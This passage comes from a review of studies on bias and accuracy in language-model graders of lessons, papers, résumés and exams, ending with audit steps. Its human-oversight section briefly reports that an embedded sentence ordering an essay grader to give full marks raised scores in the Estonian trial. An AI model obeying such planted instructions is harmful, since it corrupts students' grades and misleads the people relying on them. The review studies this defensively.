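The lessons come from a research project that also estimated each teacher's value added, which is how much a class's test scores rose over the year compared with the rise expected from the pupils' earlier results and circumstances. Hardy and Kim could therefore compare the models with both the experts and what pupils learned.

They did this by looking at pairs of lessons. If a model and an expert put the same lesson first, the pair counts as an agreement, and if they put different lessons first, it counts as a disagreement. Leaving ties aside, the measure is

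tau = (agreements − disagreements) / all pairs

It runs from −1 to 1, and a grader that is equally harsh with everyone loses nothing on it.

The models' ratings agreed with one another much more than with the experts' ratings. One model's ratings of behaviour management were closer to another model's ratings of a different skill than to the experts' ratings of behaviour management. The models seem to have applied one general standard of a good lesson to every skill in the rubric.

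That idea did not match what pupils learned. The experts' ratings correlated only weakly with value added, with a tau between 0.02 and 0.12 on the four tasks that Hardy and Kim analysed in detail. Many of the models' ratings correlated negatively with it. On dealing with pupils' mistakes, tau was typically about −0.15, which means that, given two classes, the models rated the one that learned less higher slightly more often than not. Models built for longer reasoning did no better.

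Combining models made Hardy and Kim's results worse, although it usually helps when models make different errors, because the errors partly cancel. They first gave more weight to models that did well on a test of teaching knowledge, and tau for dealing with mistakes fell to about −0.28. They then kept only the lessons on which three models gave identical ratings, and tau for behaviour management on those lessons was below −0.2. A school that trusted unanimous ratings from three models would have been relying on errors the models shared.

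Value added is a noisy measure, and a short piece of one lesson is weak evidence about a year of learning. Hardy and Kim repeated the analysis after adjusting for class size, pupils' backgrounds, the school and other influences, and the average link was still negative on all seven tasks, from −0.12 to −0.36. But the 16 models agree closely, so their results don't independently confirm one another. If their shared idea of a good lesson happened to fit these classrooms badly, all of them would look bad.

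### Where the error comes from

Hardy and Kim next asked whether a school could fix the problem by choosing a better model or prompt. For each combination of lesson, task, model and prompt, they squared the gap between the model's rating and the class's value added, with both on a standard scale. They then estimated how much of the variation in this error was associated with each factor. If one model were bad at everything, the model alone would account for a large share of the variation.

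| What the size of the error depends on | Share of variation |
|---|---|
| The task, the lesson, or that task in that lesson, whatever the model and prompt | 14% |
| The model or the prompt, alone or paired with each other or with a task | 15% |
| A particular model with a particular prompt on a particular task | 3% |
| How a model or prompt responds to a particular lesson | 35% |
| Everything else, including chance | 24% |

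(The rows group the paper's estimates, which are medians and so don't add up to 100%.)

The second row appears to be the source of the paper's headline figure, that the choice of model and prompt reliably accounts for only 15% of the error. That figure is imprecise because, with only three prompts to compare, the plausible range for the prompt's own share runs from 0% to 58%.

The paper also concludes that the models share their errors and that common pretraining explains much of this. The table only weakly supports that conclusion. Its largest row, at 35%, consists of cases in which one model misjudges a lesson that another judges better. The models therefore differ, but a buyer can't know in advance which one will better judge a given lesson. A low figure for model choice means that buyers can't rely on switching models to get better judgments, but it doesn't mean that all the models make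 the same mistakes.

The evidence that models share errors is stronger when the analysis tracks whether each rating was too high or too low. The portion of the variation that depends only on the combination of task and lesson then rises from 4% to 12%, so models tend to err in the same direction even when the size of the error differs. Across all seven tasks, at most about 56% of the variation involves the model or prompt, so at least about 44% involves neither.

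### What else could make models agree

Even a large error shared by the models would not show that pretraining caused it. Hardy and Kim ran a similar analysis on the human experts, who had no pretraining in common, and found that 59% of the variation in the experts' errors depended on the task or on the task and lesson together. The corresponding figure for the models is 15%. The two analyses are not strictly comparable, but on this measure the experts shared more of their error than the models did.

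Noise in the experts' ratings is one reason to expect models to agree more with each other than with people. In the same research project, two experts' ratings of a lesson correlated at only about 0.3 on the mathematics tasks. If their errors are independent, each expert's ratings correlate with the lesson's true quality at about 0.55, the square root of 0.3. A model that rated quality perfectly would therefore correlate at about 0.55 with an expert but at 1 with another perfect model. Noise could explain much of the gap between these two kinds of agreement, but not the negative link with learning.

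The models and the experts also had different evidence. An expert watching a video can see that a pupil has stopped listening, but a model reading a transcript can't. Two readers of the same transcript will tend to agree with each other more than with somebody who saw the lesson. Hardy and Kim point out that smaller models trained on such transcripts predict the experts' ratings fairly well, so transcripts do contain useful evidence. But this doesn't show how much of the disagreement comes from the lack of video. Having experts rate some lessons from transcripts alone could settle that question.

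Post-training is another possible cause. The models tested included post-trained ones such as DeepSeek-R1, and some biases, as described earlier, barely appear before that stage. The study did not compare base and tuned versions of the same models.

Pretraining remains a plausible cause. The web has almost no recordings of real primary-school lessons, largely because laws protect children's privacy, and even fewer with expert ratings. Models from different companies would all have to infer what good teaching looks like from the same kinds of writing about it. The evidence is consistent with this explanation and with the others.

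### Black and White teachers

*All that Glitters* (Hardy, 2025), an earlier paper that used lessons from the same project, compared groups of teachers, which Hardy and Kim did not do. It analysed ChatGPT's ratings of 223 teachers, which Wang and Demszky had collected in 2023. The model received a transcript that marked each speaker as teacher or student, and a description of what to rate. The prompts did not mention the teacher's race.

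Human ratings of lessons are too unreliable to treat as correct, so Hardy used a relative of the Rasch model described earlier. It also estimates whether a rater's severity differs between Black and White teachers, and for a fair rater that difference is zero. Hardy reports an average of −0.62 on a standardized scale, which means Black teachers were rated more harshly than White teachers whose lessons deserved the same score. It is unclear whether this average covers all the raters or only ChatGPT with its three prompts. But in Hardy's summary, ChatGPT was less fair than the human raters on three of the four tasks, with no clear result on the fourth.

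Hardy suspects that the model reacted to African American English, as the models studied by Hofmann and colleagues did. Nobody has tested this on the lessons, and other explanations are possible. The transcripts also contain the pupils' speech, so a teacher might lose points because of how the class talks. The human experts could see the teachers on video, and if race influenced their ratings, it also influenced the estimate of what each lesson deserved.

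ChatGPT's ratings also barely correlated with an expert's (between 0.04 and 0.12), and Hardy estimates that adding them to a human's ratings would have made the result less reliable. The model is now three years old, and the findings are best read as a warning that bias can enter ratings even when the input contains no name or label.

Hardy's own models, small language models trained on the experts' ratings, did better. They correlated with an expert at 0.39 to 0.46 on the same four tasks and were at least as fair as the human raters on them. On one other rubric item, however, all of them rated Black teachers too harshly. Fewer than 1% of the training examples for that item had the top rating, so the models may have learned from a few unrepresentative lessons. A follow-up, *Measuring Teaching with LLMs* (Hardy, 2025), reports that the combined scores of such custom models do align with pupils'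 learning, the opposite of what Hardy and Kim found for prompted models. This suggests that training on scored lessons can make up for at least some of what a model lacks after pretraining.

### One paper under several names

Researchers can test a model for bias by changing the author's name on a research paper, whereas they can't have a different teacher give the same lesson. At many journals, reviewers know who wrote the paper, and some of those reviewers now use language models to help them.

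*Justice in Judgment* (Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models, most of them small and all now old, on 252 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Half of the papers had been accepted. The models rated each paper from 1 to 10. Each prompt named one author and one university, and the researchers changed a single detail at a time. Eight of the universities rank high in international tables and eight lower.

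All nine models gave the higher rating to the stronger university more often than to the weaker one. For papers accepted by the conference, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite favoured the stronger university in 25.2% of comparisons and the weaker one in 7.4%, and the rest were ties. The figures for GPT-4o mini were 15.3% and 6.2%. Some models' reviews included reasons for the rating. One model's review included the sentence "The authors are from CMU, so that's a good sign," and another's included the comment that an author at the University of Lagos might lack resources.

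The university could affect the decision itself. QwQ 32B rated 21.4% of the rejected papers highly enough for acceptance when the university was stronger, and 17.5% when it was weaker. It would have turned down 3.2% of the accepted papers with the stronger university and 7.9% with the weaker one. The decision changed for only four or five papers in a hundred, but those are the borderline papers for which an editor is most likely to want a second opinion.

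An author's record mattered at least as much. In at least a fifth of its comparisons, each model rated an author with 100 publications in top venues higher than one with none, and the reverse was rare. Most models also preferred a senior researcher to an undergraduate. Gender had no consistent effect. GPT-4o mini slightly preferred women, and Gemini's preference depended on the university and on whether the conference had accepted the paper.

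### The rating a model gives and the one it almost gave

The study also used a second kind of rating. A model's stated rating is the whole number it finds most likely. Behind that number is a probability for each of the ten possible ratings, and these imply an average:

implied rating = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10)

In the earlier example of an essay in standard English and in dialect, the most likely score was 4 for both versions, but the implied rating was 3.60 for the standard English version and 3.52 for the dialect version. A preference can therefore show up in the implied rating even when the most likely score is the same.

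For open models, whose probabilities the researchers could read, the contrast looks dramatic. These are results for accepted papers:

| Model | Stated rating: stronger university higher / weaker higher | Implied rating: stronger higher / weaker higher |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 4.3% / 1.5% | 68.6% / 26.6% |
| Mistral Small | 14.0% / 5.5% | 65.3% / 29.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.7% / 1.1% | 56.8% / 27.7% |
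| QwQ 32B | 22.7% / 9.8% | 49.8% / 29.6% |

Macharla Vasu and colleagues describe this as hidden bias, which post-training may have masked without removing. Their figures allow a simpler reading, because most of the jump comes from having fewer ties. Ministral's stated ratings tied in 94% of comparisons because they were whole numbers, while its implied ratings, kept to two decimal places, tied in only 5%. Excluding ties, the stronger university was rated higher 74% of the time in stated ratings and 72% in implied ones. The figures are 72% and 69% for Mistral Small, and 70% and 63% for QwQ, but Llama's rises from 61% to 67%. The implied ratings show the same lean in many more papers, but the lean is generally no stronger.

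These results also don't show how large the preference is, since a difference of one hundredth of a point counts as a win. Rounding to a whole number hides any small preference, whether or not a developer has tried to suppress it. To show that post-training masked the preference, someone would have to compare implied ratings before and after post-training. If a journal ranked submissions by implied ratings, small preferences that whole numbers mostly hide would affect the ranking.

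### How large the prestige effect is

Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prestige over merit*, measured the effect in one old model, GPT-4o mini. They used ten recent papers from the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, in fields from microbiology to economics. They varied the author's name and university, using 40 names and placing the author at Harvard, Stanford or a much less famous public university in Massachusetts or California. The model acted first as editor and then as reviewer, and produced 402,500 responses.

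Affiliation with one of the less famous universities lowered the editor's quality score by about 1.0% and the reviewer's by about 0.6%. It also raised recommendations to reject from 6.7% to 7.2%, which was only just significant. The average effects of gender and race were 0.3% or less on every outcome. One combination of gender and university stood out after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. Women fared worse relative to men at the less famous universities than at the famous ones, by 1.6 percentage points in recommendations to reject.

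These effects are small, and the large number of responses makes them look more general than they are. Repeating a question 50 times gives a precise answer about ten papers and four universities, but little information about other papers and universities. All ten papers had also been good enough for a selective journal. Howell and colleagues expect prestige to matter more for weaker submissions, where a small change in score can change the decision, and they are probably right, but this is untested.

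Simply naming an author had a larger effect. The reviewer recommended rejection 1.7 percentage points less often when the prompt gave a name and university than when it gave neither. Only 500 responses, 50 for each paper, came from prompts that gave neither, so this figure is much less certain than the total number of responses suggests.

The researchers also had another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano, generate 8,000 CVs for the same names and universities. In these CVs, 54.6% of the men and 31.1% of the women had tenure, a permanent academic post. The real figures in American universities are 53.7% and 40.8%. The model also made tenure more common at the prestigious universities, though it is actually more common at institutions that do less research. A model's associations about careers can therefore be strong and partly false. But the same names that produced a wide gender gap in the CVs produced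 almost none in the reviews, so these associations are a poor guide to how a model scores actual work.

Removing names is the obvious remedy, and it is easier with a model than with people, because the model receives only what the journal sends. It can still fail for well-known work. Before the researchers reworded the titles and abstracts, GPT-4o mini correctly identified who wrote six of the ten papers.

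Human reviewers favour prestige too. Howell and colleagues cite a randomized trial at an economics journal in which hiding authors' identities lowered the acceptance rate for people from top universities. Neither audit had human reviewers rate the same papers with the same changes, so they can't show whether using a model would make a journal's decisions more or less fair.

### Applicants whom models favour, and underpay

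The fear of inherited bias is most familiar in hiring, but some results there contradict it. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, gave seven models 120 real résumés with the names changed. Some names were typically male or female, and others were neutral but followed by pronouns such as "she/her". The models separately judged how qualified each applicant was, whether to hire them, and what to pay them.

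Across the models, women were 14.46% more likely to be hired than men with the same résumé, and the models generally rated the women as better qualified. Yet all the models except GPT-4 and Gemini recommended lower pay for women on average. The largest gap was for consulting jobs under one prompt, where Mistral offered women 89 cents for each dollar it offered men. Across all industries, the gap was less than 3 cents.

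The paper appeared in 2026, but the experiments come from a 2024 thesis and used models such as Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, so the numbers are out of date. The pattern is still instructive. The models favoured women when asked about hiring but men when asked about pay, so an auditor who tested only one would have been misled. Gerszberg and colleagues suggest that the models may overcompensate when a question looks like a test of fairness. A question about salary might not trigger that reaction, though the study has no direct evidence on this.

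They also tried asking the models for reasons and adding a statement about diversity and fair treatment to the prompt. Neither reliably reduced bias. However, their measure of bias, 1 minus the p-value, averaged over pairs of genders, is a weak basis for comparing remedies. A p-value depends on the number of answers as well as the size of a gap, so with thousands of answers a trivial gap can score close to the maximum. Asking for reasons had a clearer side effect, making the models 15% to 40% less likely to hire anyone. An employer who added this request halfway through a recruitment round would treat later applicants more harshly than earlier ones.

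Newer evidence points to smaller effects. Howell and colleagues cite an audit of leading models that found modest differences in favour of women and non-White applicants, and Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant effect of names. The effect on pay is less certain, because the models in Vohra and Ravikiran's study did not set salaries.

### Performance reviews

There is much less evidence about people who already have a job. In *Unveiling Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Huang (2024) had GPT-4 write short evaluations of two imaginary university teachers, Mary Woods and John Woods, in six subjects. The evaluations used more words about being approachable and supportive for Mary, and more words about being entertaining for John.

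The prompt gave GPT-4 a name, a gender and a subject, but nothing about how either person taught. The model had to invent everything else, with no facts to use instead of stereotypes. A real review starts from a record of someone's work, and a model might rely on stereotypes much less if it had that record. Huang also studied wording, not scores, so the results make it plausible that a model could describe equally good employees differently, but they don't show whether it would rate them differently.

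Managers' notes could be a larger source of bias. Huang summarises research in which human reviewers called women hardworking and men brilliant, and gave women vaguer advice on how to improve. A model that turns such notes into a rating could repeat the manager's bias without adding any of its own. A proper test would keep the record of work the same and vary both the name and the wording of the notes, to see which affects the model's rating more. Until such results exist, the lesson ratings are the closest evidence about appraisal at work, because they score what a person did and feed into real evaluations.

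### How this differs from marking students

Prestige is a stronger cue in professional work than in most student work, because a paper or résumé usually names an institution and an exam script normally doesn't. Howell and colleagues suggest that developers have trained models to avoid racial and gender bias but not status bias. This would explain why the university had a more consistent effect than gender in both peer-review studies, although neither study tested this.

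It is also harder to decide when using prestige is a mistake. The author's university is irrelevant to the quality of a paper that the reviewer can read in full, but an employer reading a résumé may have good reason to count a degree from a demanding university. Employers seldom define what they are assessing as carefully as exam bodies do, so it is often unclear whether such a degree is part of it.

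Exams are also easier to audit because hundreds of people answer the same question. Two lessons may differ in topic, class and time of year, and two careers have even less in common. This makes it hard to find people of equal merit in different groups, and an auditor can't set a fixed standard by collecting many answers to one task. Swapping the names on papers and résumés avoids the problem. It doesn't work for a lesson, where the way the teacher speaks throughout may reveal the teacher's group.

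Professional work sometimes has a later outcome, as the lessons did, so an auditor need not rely only on human ratings. But these outcomes are biased too. Citations, for example, partly reflect an author's fame. In hiring, an employer learns how well people perform only if it hires them, so if a model wrongly rejects strong applicants from one group, the employer can't detect the error from its performance records.

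## What is known from grading systems in use

In most of the studies above, models scored old essays, invented résumés or recorded lessons, and nobody's grade depended on the result. Real grades could be more informative because they cover whole populations of students. But the organizations that hold them choose what to publish, and the figures that attract the most attention are often counts of complaints. Texas, for example, has published both complaint figures and a detailed technical report.

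### How Texas scores written answers

In December 2023, Texas began using an automated engine to score written answers on STAAR, its state school tests. The state estimated that scoring essays by hand would take four to five times as many people and cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year (Menchaca, 2026, *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*).

The Texas Education Agency's technical report *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* describes how the state's reading and writing tests are scored. An automated engine scores every answer, then sends some to human scorers, including a random 10%, those with unusual features, and those for which it estimates the lowest chance of matching a human's score. The human scorers don't see the engine's score, and their score replaces it. In spring 2024, students wrote 9.7 million answers, and 71.8% of the final scores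 came from the engine alone.

The engine uses measures of grammar, spelling and sentence variety, along with features related to meaning. Cambium, the company that runs it, trained it on human-scored answers, so it resembles a fine-tuned grader more than a prompted one. The technical report doesn't specify whether the meaning-related features come from a pretrained language model. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported only that the engine may use technology similar to chatbots'. If the engine contains no pretrained language model, its record provides no evidence about bias inherited from one.

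The engine is trained on human scores for each question, which separates it from generative AI such as ChatGPT more clearly than the distinction state officials draw. They say the engine does not "learn" from one response to the next, but a chatbot's weights don't change while it scores essays either. Cambium also retrained the engine on some of the spring 2024 answers a few days after testing ended, then rescored everything.

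### What the rescoring figures can show

Schools can ask for a human to rescore a written answer. Menchaca reports 2,758 such requests for the reading tests in spring 2024, 21,620 in spring 2025 and 64,489 in spring 2026. In 2026, the state raised more than 13,300 reading scores after these reviews. Computers had originally scored 58% of them and humans the other 42%.

The 58% has to be compared with the share of all answers that the engine scored. If that share was still about 72% in 2026, the engine produced a smaller share of the raised scores than of all first scores, and an answer first scored by a human would have been about 1.8 times as likely to have its score raised. That wouldn't show that people score worse than the engine, because they get the answers that are hardest for the engine to score.

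The figures also can't show bias against a group, because schools choose which answers to challenge. Suppose two groups of students each have 1,000 scores that are too low. If schools challenge half of the first group's scores and a tenth of the second's, the state will raise 500 scores in one group and 100 in the other, even though the engine treated both groups alike. Money may affect these choices. According to CBS News' *Dozens of Arlington ISD campuses get improved ratings after appeal to TEA*, the Arlington school district paid more than $170,000 to have 4,300 tests rescored, or about $40 each. The district had a reason to pay because test scores affect schools' public ratings, and several campuses rose by a full letter grade.

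A raised score doesn't prove that the first score was wrong, either. When Dallas had thousands of tests rescored, about a third received higher scores. But a judge quoted in Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* observed that rescoring shows whether the engine and a person agreed, not which of them was right. Human scorers often disagree with each other too. In the 2024 technical report, pairs of them gave the same score to 76% of two-point short answers on average. If a school picks out answers whose scores look too low, a second reading will raise many of them, whether a person or the engine scored them first.

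Two other events in Texas could be mistaken for evidence about the engine. Zeros rose sharply on the first tests it scored, and the state attributed the rise partly to students retaking the exam. A testing specialist told the Fort Worth Star-Telegram that zeros seemed to have risen in human-graded tests as well. In September 2026, the state gave extra credit to about 27,200 students, but Menchaca (2026), in *11 Texas districts, campuses to see A-F ratings increase*, reports that the engine had scored none of those answers.

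### Texas scores by student group

The 2024 technical report contains much better evidence than the complaints. The engine sends a random tenth of answers to human scorers, so the state could compare machine and human scores on 917,312 answers without any school choosing the sample. These are the average differences between machine and human scores, in standard deviations. A positive number means the machine scored higher (the agency's own tables use the opposite sign).

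| Group | One-point answers | Two-point answers | Essays, language conventions | Essays, ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Male | 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.01 | 0.03 |
| Black | 0.00 | 0.02 | −0.01 | 0.03 |
| Latino | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| White | 0.01 | 0.04 | −0.03 | 0.02 |
| Low-income | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| English learners | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

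The differences are tiny, at most 0.04 between any two groups in a column. Averages can hide unfair scoring when errors cancel out, but the engine also agreed closely with humans within each group, with kappas between 0.78 and 0.91. The engine missed the state's target for English learners on one of the eight two-point questions, where it matched the human score 77.8% of the time and two humans matched each other 83.6% of the time.

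The gaps are somewhat larger on single essay questions, but they don't disadvantage English learners. On the ninth-grade essay, the engine's marks for language conventions were 0.13 standard deviations below human graders' marks for White students and 0.04 below for English learners. Compression of the scale, described earlier, could explain this, because the engine gave full marks for conventions to 20% of those essays and humans gave them to 26%.

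This is strong evidence that the 2024 engine reproduced the average human score for each of these groups. It is weaker evidence of fairness, because the engine may have copied a bias that the human scorers share, and the state did not publish the conditional score difference. About a quarter of the answers in the comparison were also used to train or check the engine, which may make agreement look slightly better than it was. There are no separate rows for Asian students or students with disabilities.

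The comparison also leaves out essays that got an automatic zero. The engine gives a zero, with no human check, to essays that have eight words or fewer, mostly copy the reading passage or the question, or are written mainly in Spanish. About 10% of essays got a zero under these and similar rules. The report doesn't break them down by group, but its sample sizes suggest that English learners had a larger share of their essays removed before the comparison than White students did. In ninth grade, the random sample contained 12,704 answers by English learners to a two-point question but only 10,117 of their essays, or 20% fewer. For White students, the difference was 7%. Many of the removed essays probably deserved a zero, but a student with little English may borrow heavily from the passage, and these figures don't show whether a human would have given such an essay any credit.

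The state has widened its checks. According to ESC Region 13's *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions and Facts*, the pre-launch study compared only male, female, Black, Latino and White students. The results above are for spring 2024, so they are not conclusive evidence about the engine that scored the 2026 tests.

### A national trial in Estonia

Estonia plans to move its school-leaving exams onto computers and has considered using language models to help mark them. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* tested this on 1,545 essays from the 2024 trial exams, each marked by two human assessors. The essays are real exam work, but no student's result depended on the models.

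The models received the official rubric and scored each of its nine parts separately, for a total of up to 27 points. Their average marks ranged from 3.66 points below the human average to 4.68 above it. GPT-4.1's average was 1.71 points above the human average for ninth graders and 4.68 above it for twelfth graders. Prompting it to be less lenient with the older students reduced their excess only to 4.27. According to the paper's own table, between 36% and 68% of total marks fell within the range of the human scores, depending on the model and grade, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that the models always stayed within that range.

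The main text gives no results by student group, although the data included each student's sex. The trial therefore shows how severely the models graded overall, but not whether they graded equally severely for boys and girls or for students from different language backgrounds.

Estonia's existing upper-secondary essay exam, which is marked entirely by people, offers a comparison with the Texas appeals. Two experts mark every essay, and a third joins if their scores differ by more than 30%. In 2024, 8.5% of essays needed a third marker. Of the 96 students who appealed that year, 60% got a higher score, as did 51% of the 69 who appealed the year before. The appeals are few and chosen by students, so the rates can't be compared directly with those in Texas, but they show that a high success rate on appeal doesn't necessarily mean the software is faulty.

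### AI judges in English schools

No More Marking, a British company, runs writing assessments for schools by comparative judgement. A judge sees two pieces of writing and picks the better one, and software combines many such choices into a scale. Around April 2025, the company added AI judges alongside the human ones. *The black box of AI assessment* (Christodoulou and Wheadon, 2026) gives the company's own account of the results.

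Two human judges agree on which piece of writing is better about 85% of the time, and an AI judge agrees with a human 82% to 83% of the time. In one project, some schools had human judges and others had AI judges, and pupils' results correlated with those from earlier assessments about equally well in both groups. Christodoulou reviews the largest disagreements and finds that most come from people pressing the wrong button or struggling to read bad handwriting.

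These results are encouraging for accuracy, but the account doesn't break them down by pupil group. If the AI agreed with humans on only 60% of the comparisons involving one group's writing, and those made up a tenth of the total, 85% agreement on the rest would still produce the 82.5% overall that the company reports. Nothing suggests that this is happening, but the published figure can't rule it out. Agreement by group is also worth checking because the AI compares texts side by side, and Kondapally and colleagues found that dialect bias mostly grew when a model saw two texts that way.

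### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act treats AI systems that evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk. Their developers must manage risks, document how the system works and provide for human oversight. Article 10 requires developers to examine their training and test data for biases that could lead to discrimination. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to include, where appropriate, the system's performance for specific groups. An exam body would therefore have grounds to ask a supplier for results by group, though Article 13 doesn't oblige anyone to publish them.

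The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as education, so buyers need to check the date in the current consolidated text. The Estonian researchers conclude that the Act rules out fully automated grading of important exams. The Act's article on oversight is less specific. It requires that people be able to understand, disregard and override the system's output, but not that a person approve every score.

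In its 2024 policy on AI, England's exam regulator, Ofqual, stated that using AI as the sole marker of students' work did not comply with its regulations, which require human judgment. The rule applies to regulated qualifications such as GCSEs, not to a school's own writing assessments.

In the United States, Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars schools that receive federal money from discriminating by race, colour or national origin. Other federal laws cover sex and disability. These duties apply whether a person or a machine does the grading. But inherited bias is rarely intended, which weakens a student's legal position. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court held that individuals can't sue under Title VI rules over practices that merely have unequal effects. The ruling left enforcement to federal agencies, and an executive order of April 2025 directed them to give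 such cases low priority. A family may therefore find it easier to challenge a single score under a state's appeal procedure than a pattern of scores in federal court.

### Whether human review is a safeguard

These rules rely heavily on human review, but the term covers very different arrangements. In Texas, a person scores the answer without seeing the engine's score. In many classroom tools, the teacher sees a proposed score and can accept or change it. The second arrangement is cheaper but probably a much weaker safeguard, because the proposed score can influence the teacher's judgment.

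There is no data from these deployments on how often teachers change a model's proposed score. Scorers in Texas never see a proposed score, and the Estonian models' marks never went to teachers for approval. The closest evidence is about comments, which teachers often pass on with few changes, as noted earlier. Even if the rate were known, it would be hard to interpret. If teachers changed 2% of scores, the grader might be excellent, or the teachers might be approving whatever it proposed.

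Workload gives teachers a reason to approve a model's scores quickly. Copeland (2026), in *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback*, imagines a lecturer with 50 essays of 1,500 words, each needing 200 words of feedback. That is 75,000 words to read and 10,000 to write. A lecturer who lets a model draft the feedback but still reads every essay carefully avoids only the writing. Most of the time that could be saved comes from reading less, but someone who hasn't read an essay can't judge whether its score is right.

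Careful reading would catch some failures. In the Estonian trial, adding a sentence that ordered the model to give full marks raised essay scores by an average of 6.43 points out of 27, and any attentive reader would notice that sentence. A group bias is much harder to see. In the Texas data, two trained people gave an essay the same rubric mark only 60% to 74% of the time, depending on the question and the part of the rubric, so a score one point too low would look reasonable to most reviewers. If a model gave such scores more often to one group, reviewers could approve each score without noticing the pattern.

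The Texas engine sends answers to human scorers when its confidence is low, which is more useful than a general instruction to check its work. On low-confidence short answers, it matched the human score 72.5% of the time, compared with 87.1% in the random sample, so people do see many of the answers it is likely to get wrong. But copying a prejudice from the training scores counts as a match, so the engine can have high confidence in a biased score.

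Texas has since added a check that does not depend on the engine's confidence or a district's budget. The Texas Education Agency's *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level* explains that a new state law, House Bill 8, requires automatic hand-rescoring of certain reading tests from the 2027–28 school year. The agency started early, in December 2025, with essays by students who are one point short of the next level. People therefore rescore the essays where a harsh score does the most damage, though the check misses students who are two points short. Schools do not choose which essays are rescored, so if the agency published the results by student group, they would be far better evidence about bias than the number of appeals.

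## How to audit a grader in a school, university or exam body

Texas could compare machine and human scores on more than 900,000 answers. A school with only a few hundred essays and no trained examiners can still test its own grader, because a counterfactual test needs no human scores. The procedure below has eight steps, and their order matters. An auditor has to decide what the points are for before judging whether a lost point shows bias, and has to record the model's version before testing it so that the test can be repeated.

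### Step 1: Decide which features of language may count

The school or exam body writes down what the assessment is meant to measure (the construct), then lists which language features are allowed to affect the score. For a history essay marked on its use of evidence, it might decide that students never lose points for spelling mistakes, missing articles or the habitual "be", and lose points for a vague pronoun only if the reader can't tell who is meant. A test of written English would have a different list.

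ETS's *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021) recommends an independent review of the rubric and scoring materials for wording that could be unfair. It also advises choosing sample answers that vary in grammar, length and approach at each score level, so that scorers learn to recognize a good answer in unfamiliar English. The same advice makes sense for the scored examples in a grading prompt.

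This step can reveal unfairness in the rubric itself, such as the word "fluent" in the description of a top science answer, but not whether the model follows the rubric. The models that Jadhav and colleagues tested took points off informal essays despite instructions to ignore style.

### Step 2: Record exactly what runs

The record should include the model's full version name, the date, the settings that control randomness, the complete prompt and every field of student data that accompanies the essay. It should also state whether each essay gets a new conversation, which made a difference of about 11 points in the study by Kay and colleagues.

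Sunkavalli points out that several suppliers use aliases as model names, so they can put a different model behind the same name. To detect such a change, Sunkavalli had every model score the same 12 essays at the start, middle and end of data collection, with randomness at its lowest setting. A school can run the same check every week at very little cost.

Many products hide their prompt, but a district can ask the supplier for a log of one complete request. The log may reveal data that nobody meant to send, such as a student's English-learner status, but it doesn't show whether the model uses that data.

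### Step 3: Run counterfactual tests

The auditor takes real essays, removes the names, and has the product score each one with different cues about the writer. The test should use the same screens, batch size and settings as the teachers, because a result for one format may not hold for another. Vohra and Ravikiran recommend testing several formats for this reason.

Different cues can produce opposite results, so the auditor needs more than one. When Tonneau and colleagues used three lists of names, the changes in the models' answers correlated at about 0.99, so a second list adds almost nothing. The changes caused by dialect correlated at only about 0.49 with those caused by other cues. A sensible set for a school is therefore one list of names, the labels in its own student records, and a detail inside the essay, such as a neighbourhood or a shop. The auditor should pair every essay with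 every cue, so that no group gets weaker essays.

The number of essays depends on the smallest effect worth finding and on how much the score differences vary from essay to essay:

pairs needed = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation of differences)² / effect²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the chosen size if it exists. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.6 points, detecting an effect of 0.1 points takes 2.8² × 0.36 / 0.01, or about 282 pairs. A pilot with about 30 pairs gives a rough estimate of the standard deviation for a particular grader. If that estimate is 0.9 points, the audit needs about 635 pairs.

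Auditors can test their analysis by planting a known disparity in the scores. They first shuffle the two cues at random within each pair, which removes any real average effect but keeps the variation. They then choose one cue, subtract 0.1 from every score now assigned to it, and run the usual analysis. Over many shuffles, the analysis should detect the planted gap about 80% of the time, and it should report a gap only about 5% of the time when nothing is subtracted.

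Planting checks the arithmetic, but not whether the model associates the names with a group. If it doesn't, the test will find no bias, however large the sample. The auditor can check this by asking the model, in a separate session, to guess the writer's group. The test also misses any bias triggered by the writer's own English.

### Step 4: Reword answers and have people score both versions

A speaker of the dialect or variety rewords each essay, and a second speaker checks that the result sounds natural and has the same meaning. Software can produce a first draft. Tonneau and colleagues had a language model translate their prompts into African American English and a native speaker review the translations.

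It helps to work in both directions. Rewriting a standard English essay in dialect may damage it, which makes the grader's penalty look too large. Rewriting a student's dialect essay in standard English may also damage it, but this makes the penalty look too small. If the standard version scores higher in both cases, damage from rewriting is an unlikely explanation. (An editor can also improve an argument by accident, so the second speaker has to watch for that too.)

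Teachers then score both versions for content, without knowing about the rewording. No teacher sees both versions of the same essay. If the machine takes off more marks than the teachers do, the difference is the estimate of its bias.

This test takes the most work in the audit because human scores are noisy. If the difference between the two versions' scores has a standard deviation of 0.8 for teachers and 0.6 for the machine, the excess has a standard deviation of about 1.0. Detecting an excess of 0.1 would then take 784 essays, and detecting 0.2 would take 196. For most schools 0.2 is a reasonable target, since reading both versions of 196 essays takes about 33 hours at five minutes per reading.

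The test shows whether the grader reacts to wording, which changing the name cannot reveal. It can miss a bias that the grader shares with the teachers, because subtracting the teachers' deduction also subtracts their bias. The auditor should therefore report the grader's full deduction as well as the amount by which it exceeds the teachers' deduction.

### Step 5: Compare machine and human scores by group

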